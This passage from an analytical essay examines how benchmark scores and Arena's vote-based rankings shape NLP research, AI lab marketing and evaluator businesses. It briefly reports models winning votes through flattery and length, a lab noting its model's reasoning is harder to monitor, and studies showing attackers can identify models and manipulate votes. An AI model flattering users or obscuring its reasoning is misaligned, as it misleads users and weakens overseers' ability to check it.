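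The evidence about hiring and promotion is thinner and mostly indirect. If most NLP jobs are publication-oriented, scores affect careers at least through the reviewers who decide what gets published. But a hiring committee can count papers without looking at benchmarks, and the number of papers could capture researchers too. A researcher might be as cynical as Ben about benchmarks and still have come to measure his life by how many papers he has published. Nguyen's example of application capture, the academic who judges articles by citations and journal rank, is closer to this than to capture by a leaderboard.

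### A metric that few members endorse

A metric can govern a field even if most of the field's members dislike it. Suppose that only 12% of researchers are content with the focus on benchmarks, as the survey found, and that everyone reviews papers according to their own beliefs. A paper with three reviewers would still have a 32% chance of getting at least one from that minority (1 − 0.88³). An author who thinks the minority is 35%, as the average respondent did, would estimate that chance at 73% (1 − 0.65³).

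One hostile review can get a paper rejected, so a sensible author includes a table of winning benchmark results whether or not they believe in benchmarks. Reviewers then see few papers without such a table, and those papers start to look unfinished. Even reviewers who dislike benchmarks may begin to ask for the table.

Nguyen's definition of value capture covers groups, and a footnote adds that some loosely organised communities may have values without being cohesive enough to count as agents. NLP seems to be such a community. It has rich values, which its conferences write into their instructions to reviewers, and it does something like practical reasoning when it decides which papers to publish and whom to hire. If scores settle those decisions in practice, then the field, like Chloe, describes its values in the old way but applies them through a metric. This could be true of the field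 even if every member were like Ben.

A sceptic could reply that the word "capture" adds nothing here. Each researcher is responding sensibly to what she expects the others to do, as the law school deans were, and economists already call this a coordination problem. A field has no mind in which a number could replace a richer goal.

The sceptic is right about any single year, but a field's members change over time. Students learn what a good paper looks like by reading published ones and having their own reviewed. If one generation of cynical researchers publishes only papers with tables showing their method winning, the next may never learn that the tables were a concession. Some of its members would then adopt the score as their goal before they had formed their own values, which Nguyen counts as capture. The survey would probably have missed this, because a third of its respondents were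 doctoral students but only 2% were master's students or undergraduates.

A field whose researchers play along with benchmarks needs a different remedy from one whose researchers are captured. There is no point in persuading researchers that benchmarks get too much attention if 88% already think so. They would need to learn that their colleagues agree with them, or conferences would have to change the rules. Michael and colleagues hoped that publishing their results would create common ground for discussion. A year later, authors were still complaining about "not SOTA" reviews, and the NLP researchers at Waterloo still felt the pressure in 2026. Nobody measured the pressure the same way twice, so it may have eased, but publicity alone did not end it.

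### An experiment that could tell them apart

None of these studies compares what individual researchers say about benchmarks with how they review. Complaints that a paper is "not SOTA" could all come from the 12% who like the emphasis on scores, in which case the other 88% are reviewing in line with their stated values. The complaints could also come from people who said in the survey that they dislike that emphasis.

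A conference could test whether researchers are captured or playing along. It would first ask its reviewers, in confidence, whether the field focuses too much on benchmarks. Some weeks later it would send each of them one of two versions of a paper, identical except that the new method scores slightly above the best published result in one and slightly below it in the other, by a margin too small to mean anything. Reviewers who said the field focuses too much on benchmarks should recommend both versions equally often. If they favour the higher-scoring version, the score is influencing them more than their stated values allow.

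They might do that because they are captured or because they are tired. To find out which, the conference could give half of the reviewers more time and ask them to write down what the paper teaches before they see its table of results. If the preference for the winning version disappears among them, it was probably a shortcut taken under pressure. If it remains, application capture becomes much more likely. If reviewers recommended the winning version 50% of the time and the losing one 35% of the time, the conference would need about 170 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and considerably more to show that extra time reduced it.

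Testing authors requires a different experiment, one that takes away the reward. A conference could accept some papers based on their research plans, before the results are known. It would have to choose them by lot from a pool of good plans, because the authors who care least about scores would be the quickest to volunteer. Researchers could then compare the computing logs of authors with and without a guaranteed place. People like Ben should stop tuning once their place is safe, and either run experiments that explain the method or move on to another project, while people like Chloe would keep trying to raise the score. The guarantee would not remove every reward, because a record score might still bring an author citations or a job offer.

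## What does a high score buy an AI lab?

A researcher's main reward for a record score is a publication. An AI lab that announces a record with a new model hopes to attract customers, journalists, investors and staff. It is fairly easy to show that these audiences see the scores, but much harder to show that they act on them.

### Who reads launch scores?

Journalists treat scores as news. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said that the frontier had "changed hands again this week". That sentence did not explain that "the frontier" meant the top score on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks compiled by one AI testing company, Artificial Analysis. The new model had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index.

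TechCentral (2026), a South African news site, published a buyer's guide that used public leaderboards to name a front-runner for each of nine uses, from office work to music. The guide also warned that the top ten chat models on Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes, were within about 30 points of each other. With a 30-point gap, voters prefer the higher-ranked model only about 54% of the time, and the guide said the models differed more in price than in quality.

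Some large customers run their own tests. On the launch page for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the software company Cognition and the trading firm Jane Street praised the model's results on their internal benchmarks. OpenAI chose these testimonials, so they are poor evidence about the model, but they show that such firms don't rely on public scores alone.

The evidence about other audiences is mostly anecdotal. Hardt's remark that executives recite their MMLU scores to shareholders shows what executives think shareholders want to hear, but not whether anyone invested because of a score. Engineers may well prefer to join the lab with the leading model, but pay and colleagues matter to them too. DARPA used error rates to judge speech research it was paying for, but we can only guess whether a launch table has ever changed what governments buy or regulate.

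### One launch table

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 40 rows of scores for six models: two from OpenAI, three Claude models from Anthropic and one from Google.

Thirteen of the 40 rows have no competitor's score. In the other 27, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five. Google's model has a score in only eight rows. OpenAI labelled eight rows as internal tests, which are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI picked five tests for the charts at the top of the page, and Astra leads on all of them.

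These rows show some of the other choices behind the table:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best competitor | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 57.9% | 55.8% | Charted at the top of the page |
| BenchCAD (engineering design) | 95.9% | 84.3% | Claude's scores come from a modified version of the test |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% | OpenAI tested the Claude models and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader |
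| ExploitBench (hacking) | 100% | 70% | Astra ran without its usual safeguards |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (programming) | 53.3% | 53.5% | Astra had extra instructions on writing clean code |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 | Astra came fourth of the six models |

The last row fits poorly with the claim to be "the world's most intelligent" model, but OpenAI printed it. Anthropic did something similar in November. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's own table for Fable 5.2 shows a Google model ahead on AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. A table with a few losses is more believable, so printing them can be both honest and good advertising.

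A score also depends on the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. OpenAI used its own harness when Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. The company says the harness changes two settings to match real use and does not target the test.

Labs also choose which effort setting to report. Models can reason for longer before they answer, at a higher cost, and OpenAI reported "the maximum at any effort". If a model has five equally good effort settings and chance typically shifts each score by two points, the best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 2.1 points, or about one and a half tasks in the 66-task version that Artificial Analysis runs. If OpenAI chose its competitors' scores the same way, the errors would roughly cancel, but some of those scores came from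 other people's tests.

OpenAI treated Anthropic's changes to tests inconsistently. In the BenchCAD row, Claude's scores reflect three modifications that Anthropic describes in its documentation. In the row for OSWorld, a test of computer use, OpenAI used the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified ones. OpenAI disclosed both decisions in footnotes, and there may be good reasons for them. Without the footnotes, nobody outside the company could list most of these choices.

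The ExploitBench score describes a model that ordinary customers couldn't buy. The test measures how well a model writes working exploits, and the version on sale refuses to write them. OpenAI also worried that its models might have seen the older software flaws in the test, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop from 100% doesn't measure contamination. Still, a lab that cared about the ability behind the score would check a suspicious result on fresh data.

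Two months later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at about 5% of the cost. The article added that Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. This difference probably made Fable look especially expensive. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because a fallback model was used on the other nine. Those nine tasks are unlikely to explain the whole lead. If Fable earned half the marks on the 113, full marks on the other nine would have raised its score by only 3.7 points.

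By late November, each of the three companies could claim first place on at least one ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a new benchmark that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that made GDPx, chose fields where it expects AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and left out government and real estate. As in the benchmark lottery, the winner depends on the choice of benchmark, but here each company can choose to cite the one it won.

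### Who paid for FrontierMath?

In 2024 OpenAI paid for a mathematics test and then announced a record score on it. Epoch AI introduced the test, FrontierMath, in November as a set of very hard, unpublished problems. More than 60 mathematicians had written them under strict instructions not to let them leak. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

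*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work or who would see it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the problems until around o3's launch. He called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI's agreement not to train models on the problems was only verbal.

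Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but many never heard even that. Epoch promised that in future it would disclose funding and access from the start.

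The holdout set was meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's results independently, but it wasn't ready when OpenAI announced the 25% score. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a lab can benefit from a test without training on it. A company with the questions and answers can score dozens of experimental models a week and keep whatever helps, as the speech researchers did with their hourly tests, while a competitor has to ask Epoch for each result. Several commenters on the LessWrong post cared more about this than about cheating, because some contributors had thought they were helping to warn the public about dangerous abilities and might instead have helped a lab build those abilities faster. Others thought that informing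 the public was worth the risk.

The access doesn't seem to have been essential for high scores in the long run. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, two Claude models scored 87.8% in OpenAI's own table in September 2026, compared with 97.6% for Astra. The secrecy still mattered in 2024 because, for about six weeks, people believed no AI company could study FrontierMath in advance, and a record on such a test is worth more than a record on a company's own test.

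Epoch says it approached several potential funders before OpenAI. One commenter roughly estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a gift of $4.1 million from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in April 2024, and much larger ones since, so money from outside the industry exists for this kind of work. In March 2025 the same funder gave $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

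### The business of evaluation

Good tests are expensive, and the companies with the most money to pay for them are the ones being tested. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026), a talk by an employee of the data company Surge, gives the example of a programming benchmark with 1,000 tasks that each take an engineer 60 hours to write. At $250 an hour, the tasks would cost $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of them as models master them. Surge sells expert human work, so it gains if people accept that cheap benchmarks are bad. Still, its figures are easy to check, and few universities could afford even half the total.

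Arena, known as LMArena until January 2026, began as a university research project. According to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, the project became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month at a valuation of $600 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports a second round in January 2026, led by the venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm.

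Arena makes its money by selling labs evaluations based on votes that the public casts for free. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the outside firm Sacra, estimates that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, up from an estimated $30 million in 2025. Sacra adds that customers pay by use, so Arena earns more when labs test and release more models. This gives Arena a reason to keep labs competing for rank and to avoid offending them. It also has a reason to be fair, because labs would stop paying for a ranking that nobody believed.

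Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they rank. Scale AI sells training data to AI labs and also runs the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, the programming test that OpenAI recommended and later disowned. Meta invested in Scale in June 2025. In July 2026 Meta's Muse Spark was second on that leaderboard, at 55%, and TechCentral described the leaderboard as independent. Nothing suggests that Scale favoured Meta's model, but a reader who knew about the investment might have wanted to check the ranking against another source.

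Rival evaluators are useful critics of each other, as long as readers remember that they are rivals. Heiner criticizes several well-known benchmarks, including APEX, which comes from Mercor, another seller of training data. He says some of APEX's expected answers contradict the files a model has to consult. He recommends Surge's own writing benchmark, which relies on professional writers. He may be right about both benchmarks, and other people can check his claim about APEX by opening the files.

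Artificial Analysis decides what counts as intelligence in its Intelligence Index. The current version, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. Private tests, which carry 60% of the weight, are harder for a lab to train on, but outsiders can't inspect them for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. The company has an interest in promoting its own index, and says it is confident that the index is more useful than any other single measure of language models.

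### Betting on first place

People also bet on leaderboards. On the prediction market Polymarket, they can buy contracts on which company will have "the best AI model" at the end of a month. The winner is the company with the top model on Arena's text ranking at noon, New York time, on the last day. Kalshi, a rival market, offers contracts on individual models and checks the same ranking two hours earlier.

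The monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million of trading on Polymarket between August 2025 and October 2026. Monthly trading peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and fell to $4 million by October 2026. The same contract can change hands many times, so people risked much less than these totals suggest.

The bettors are not captured, because someone who buys "Google" on Polymarket knows that "best" means first on Arena and may still think another model is better. Raab (2025) describes a trader who made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against OpenAI's GPT-5 when he noticed that others were misreading a ranking site. The contracts may still affect people who don't bet, since a headline that Google has a 97% chance of having "the best AI model" leaves out the definition of "best".

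Betting also gives people a financial reason to influence a ranking or trade on inside knowledge of it. Heiner has heard stories of paid voters on Arena but offers no proof. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't say what the person had bet on. The suspicious trades analysts identified around that time concerned product launches and leadership changes, not rankings.

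### Captured, or advertising?

The Astra table looks like advertising. Whoever chooses a favourable setting has to know that the score depends on it, which fits strategic compliance. But a launch table shows how a lab sells a finished model. Capture would show up earlier, when the lab decides what to build and whether it has succeeded.

The best evidence would be first-hand accounts of internal targets, such as a score that a team must reach before its model can ship, or that managers reward with promotion. Such accounts are scarce. Heiner says that marketing pressure, office politics and internal incentives push labs to keep raising scores after users have stopped noticing any improvement, but he gives no example of a target, and he is an outsider describing his company's potential customers. Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4, which shows how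 much effort a lab will put into a ranking but not what its staff believed about it.

Heiner's account suggests what to look for. At first, he says, benchmark scores and people's opinions of a model rise together. Then scores keep rising while opinions stay flat, and eventually opinions get worse. A lab that used scores as a tool would stop pursuing higher ones once opinions stopped improving. A lab that was only advertising might continue, knowing that the model was no better, for as long as the publicity was worth more than the users it lost. A captured lab would continue because it believed the model was improving.

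OpenAI's retreat from SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-bench Pro is the clearest case of a lab giving up a score. This is how a lab in control of a proxy should behave, but OpenAI had little to lose, and the move would be more convincing from a company that was winning the test. The 80.3% record on SWE-bench Pro belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though TechCentral notes that Anthropic produced that figure with its own tooling. The best score on Scale's public board was 59.1%, by an older OpenAI model.

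The Astra page contains a smaller sign that OpenAI's judgement doesn't depend entirely on scores. OpenAI admits that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and says it takes the decline seriously. But the admission is in the text, not among the table's six rows on alignment, and Astra does well in all six.

Different parts of a large lab may treat scores differently. Its marketing staff can use them as advertising while a research team judges its month by one of them. In Nguyen's example, everyone in a meeting values curiosity but then decides by the available metric. This would apply to the lab as a whole if the people choosing between two experimental models kept picking the one with the higher score, whatever they said about benchmarks.

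### What a score can't buy

Labs need customers who keep paying, and a high score doesn't secure them. Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, yet Anthropic launched it at 20% below its predecessor's price. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. Lower running costs may explain part of these cuts, but evidently neither company thought its scores would let it charge more.

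The advantage is also brief. In November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol level with it at about 15% of the cost per task. A business that had chosen Astra for its score in September would have had good reason to switch, and switching is fairly easy because most customers pay by the amount of text they process. OpenAI's November claims were largely about cost, which suggests it expected customers to ask about it.

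A company that uses a model every day will find out if it writes bad code, whatever it scored on SWE-bench. Paying customers therefore make the check that a captured researcher stops making. But they can only report what they notice. A programmer sees a failed build within minutes, while a patient who gets a confident but wrong answer about a medicine may never find out, and may come back because the answer was reassuring. Measured by revenue, that visit would be a success. Revenue is also a simple number, and it could just as easily capture a lab that set out to do something richer than sell software.

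## What happens when users' votes become the target?

A visitor to Arena types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena computes its ranking from millions of these votes. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now earns its money from the labs it ranks.

This method avoids several faults of fixed tests. Users write new questions every day, so a lab can't easily train on them in advance. There is no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. Users can also compare models on tasks without a right answer, such as writing a wedding speech. They ask what they want to know rather than what a benchmark's designers chose to include.

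A lab that judged its models by Arena's ranking might therefore lose very little if the ranking reflected what users want. Whether it does depends on how labs obtain their votes and why people vote as they do.

### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model a positive strength, π, and assumes that A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). Arena reports strengths on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a score R corresponds to π = 10^(R/400). The formula then becomes:

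P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arena's software finds the scores that make the votes it actually received most likely. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model would leave all the probabilities unchanged. For a lead of 30 points, 10^(−30/400) is 0.841, so P = 1 / 1.841 = 0.543, and the leader should win about 54% of votes. Other leads work out as follows:

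| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula also lets Arena rank two models that users have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C in about 76% of votes. This works only if the votes are collected under similar conditions, and conditions on Arena have changed. Languages other than English made up 23.9% of prompts in April 2023 and 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired before the change keeps a score based mostly on English prompts, even if it was excellent at Russian.

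### Meta's 27 private variants

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that nobody picks which results to count. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argues that Arena let a few companies do this. The study combines several sources of data from January 2024 to April 2025, covering two million comparisons and 243 models. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, so they had both inside experience of the system and an interest in finding it unfair. They began to investigate when Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

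Arena allowed companies to test unreleased models under code names. To identify the developers, the team collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this wrongly, so the counts are approximate. The team attributed 27 variants to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found another 16 Meta variants on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs.

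Arena gave the results of these tests to the company but published a score only for a model that the company released. A company could therefore test many variants and release the one that voters liked best, and the other scores would stay unpublished. Arena's rules allowed Meta's tests, whereas ImageNet's organisers had asked Baidu's team in 2015 not to submit for a year after it made too many submissions.

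Even if all 27 variants were equally good, picking the highest score would make the chosen one look better than it was. Suppose that luck typically moves each score by 10 points, which is roughly the error after 1,200 votes against opponents of similar and well-measured strength. To find how far the best score will exceed the truth on average, multiply that error by the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard normal distribution:

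2 variants: 0.56 × 10 = 6 points
10 variants: 1.54 × 10 = 15 points
27 variants: 2.00 × 10 = 20 points
50 variants: 2.25 × 10 = 22 points

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten variants. The gap between first and fifth place on Arena's text ranking was also twenty points in late November 2026, so luck of this size can greatly affect the top rankings.

Real variants differ in quality. If their true scores typically vary by 20 points and the error is still 10, the measured scores will vary by √(20² + 10²), or about 22. The best of 27 will then score about 45 points above the average variant. Luck accounts for a fifth of that, or 9 points, and the other 36 reflect voters' real preference for that variant.

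Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree mainly about how to regard those 36 points. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a benefit of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note Arena circulated in reply, objects that these numbers depend almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had simply assumed. The note adds that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job. In its main reply, Arena estimated the benefit from luck alone at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method above gives 14, so the two sides differ little on the effect of luck.

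Arena also points out that a released model keeps collecting votes, and that the selection effect does not apply to the new ones. If a variant's score is 20 points too high after its first 1,200 votes, another 10,800 votes reduce the excess to 2 points. By then, though, the launch is over and journalists have reported the original rank.

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. With margins that wide, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The result shows how much a model's rank can depend on luck, but it doesn't show a fault in Arena's statistics.

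The team also submitted two versions of a larger model that Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time if voters liked them equally. Cohere's own tests had not clearly shown which was better, so Arena's votes could have decided which one the public got. A lab that chooses this way gets the model that wins more votes, which is the better model only if voters notice everything that matters.

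### The Llama 4 that Meta ranked and the one it released

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it second on the leaderboard. The downloadable model was a different version.

Users soon noticed that the downloadable model behaved differently from the experimental version on Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, which gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena ranked the released version 32nd a few days later. The Decoder cautioned that scores in that part of the table were often close, and that even an older Qwen model ranked above some widely used Claude models.

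In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven performance to early problems at the services that ran the model. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, said when he left that "Results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

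The case looks more like strategic compliance than capture. If Meta's managers had come to equate quality with votes, they would have released the version that voters preferred. Instead, they advertised that version's rank and released a different one, which suggests they knew that votes and quality were different. They may also have had practical reasons for releasing a different version, since long answers cost more to generate. The people who tuned the experimental version may still have judged their own work by its rank, whatever the managers thought.

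### Who gets the votes and the prompts?

Besides a rank, Arena gives companies data: whenever a company's model takes part in a comparison, the company can see what the user asked. Singh and colleagues estimate from the number of comparisons that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models that have downloadable weights but keep other parts private, and 8.9% went to 41 fully open models.

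Private variants increase a company's share, and so does the rate at which Arena shows its models. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of comparisons, while models from Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, and the largest labs often had several of them. Arena also complained that an early count of open models had left out well-known ones such as Llama, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues report shares for the two groups of open models that add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is now small.

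Access to old prompts is useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again verbatim in January. Arena users also share certain interests. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, users mentioned *Star Trek* in dozens and Chaucer in none.

To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their final training data came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts that Arena users had written. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which model's answer to each prompt was better.

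| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is worth about 200 points, far more than the best of 27 variants could gain by luck. Arena fairly objects that an AI model, not human voters, judged these answers, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. But Arena published ArenaHard because its results closely match the human ranking, with a correlation of 98.6%, so training on Arena data probably helps on Arena too.

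The experiment doesn't establish that the gain is a sign of overfitting. Singh and colleagues call it one because the copies did no better on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. But training a model on real people's requests should make it better at handling them, and multiple-choice questions are a poor way to check whether that improvement is useful. A better check would be to have people who have never used Arena judge the three copies' answers.

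### Arena's new rules

Arena responded to the charge that it had an "unstated policy" of private testing by pointing to the rules it published in March 2024. The post introducing them, from LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, does mention "preview testing" of new models. Arena also said that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants at once, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

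Willison thought Arena's first response avoided the main issue. Arena had stressed that it published scores only for released models, but Willison was worried about labs testing dozens of models, choosing which to release, and hiding the other results. The public could have learned from those hidden scores how reliably a lab makes good models.

Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. By late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current rules, had fully adopted one of them:

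| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, including private ones | Not adopted: Arena shares the results privately, and companies can withdraw variants |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: companies can test several, as capacity allows |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Not adopted: Arena retires models that are unavailable or that newer or cheaper ones have overtaken |
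| Show models to users more fairly | Partly adopted: public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena has also made changes beyond the five recommendations. *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This rule is stricter than the one Arena proposed in its reply, which covered only companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. It addresses the part of a score that comes from luck, but doesn't remove the advantage of having chosen, from 27 variants, the one that voters like best.

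The rules now cover the Llama 4 case as well. A company that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Arena also gives less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, which should keep frequent exposure from distorting the scores. These changes leave the unequal access to data largely in place, because Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the companies that request them.

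### What wins a vote?

Someone comparing two answers about tenancy law can see immediately which is longer, better organised and friendlier, but finding out which is correct might take an hour. An answer can therefore win a vote because its length suggests thoroughness, its headings and bold type suggest competence, or its praise for the question pleases the person who asked.

Arena's style control estimates how much length and formatting contribute to votes and subtracts their effect. It does this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, the formula would be:

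P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + c × d)/400))

Here d is how much longer A's answer is, and c is the number of points that each unit of extra length is worth. The software estimates c and the scores together from the votes. For example, if every extra 100 words were worth 5 points and Model A's answers were typically 400 words longer than Model B's, length would give A about 20 points. Style control would then reduce a 30-point lead to about 10. The experimental Llama 4 dropped from second place to fifth under style control. That was still far above the released version's later 32nd place, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its appeal.

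Style control may also overcorrect. If long answers win because they contain more useful information, the adjustment penalises a model for being informative. Style also affects votes differently depending on the task. For this reason, Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of models that search the web in August 2025 and said it would study the matter.

Flattery is harder to measure than length. A model can praise the user in a few words of plain text, which an adjustment for length and formatting would miss. LMArena has also worked on a "sentiment control", and lists tone and emotional resonance among the things that shape people's preferences. It argues that when its data helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing!" This is reasonable for a model's manner, but less so if people prefer answers that agree with them, because a lab that trains on their votes could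 end up selling a model that flatters its users.

Arena has found that factors unrelated to an answer's merits influence votes. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and discovered that voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had handled the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both.

Surge AI, the data company, is much more critical. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, voters preferred an answer that made up something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. A coin toss would produce about 50% disagreement, so on Surge's figures the votes it checked contain no information about quality. The ranking as a whole does contain some, since it places GPT-4 from March 2023 at 307th and almost all the recent flagship models far above it. Surge's sample may have included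 many choices between answers of similar quality, and the company has a business reason to criticize public votes.

With nine million votes, random mistakes by individual voters mostly cancel out. But if most voters share a preference, such as one for confident answers, more votes only measure that preference more precisely.

### Dishonest votes

Some people might also vote for reasons unrelated to the answers. Singh and colleagues did not investigate this, but they summarise studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that attackers could identify which model wrote an answer and raise or lower its rank at low cost. These studies show that Arena was vulnerable, but they do not show that anyone has moved a model up the ranking this way.

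Arena already had bot detection and limits on voting. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter that discards conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. Two months later it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. These filters should catch careless and clumsy voters, but outsiders can't tell how many careful manipulators remain, because Arena releases only part of its data, after cleaning it.

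### The ranking in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text ranking, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by two more Google models and Meta's Muse Wonder. Carbon was 7 points ahead of the second model, so it should win about 51% of the votes between them. Four days earlier, Arena had put Carbon's lead at 5 points. The top 15 models were within 34 points of each other, so the 15th should win about 45% of its comparisons with Carbon.

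Arena's order differs from rankings based on difficult tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, which topped the Intelligence Index that month, was eighth on Arena, behind three older Claude models. OpenAI, second on that index, had no model in Arena's top 15. Its GPT-5, set to reason at length, was 113th, twelve places below a version of ChatGPT-4o from five months earlier. These differences don't show that the votes are wrong. The page describes the text ranking as showing which model is best at "everyday chat", and a model that excels at long programming tasks may be no better at suggesting a birthday present.

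The released Llama 4 Maverick fell from 32nd place to 260th, mostly because Meta and other companies released many more models.

### A preference or a first impression?

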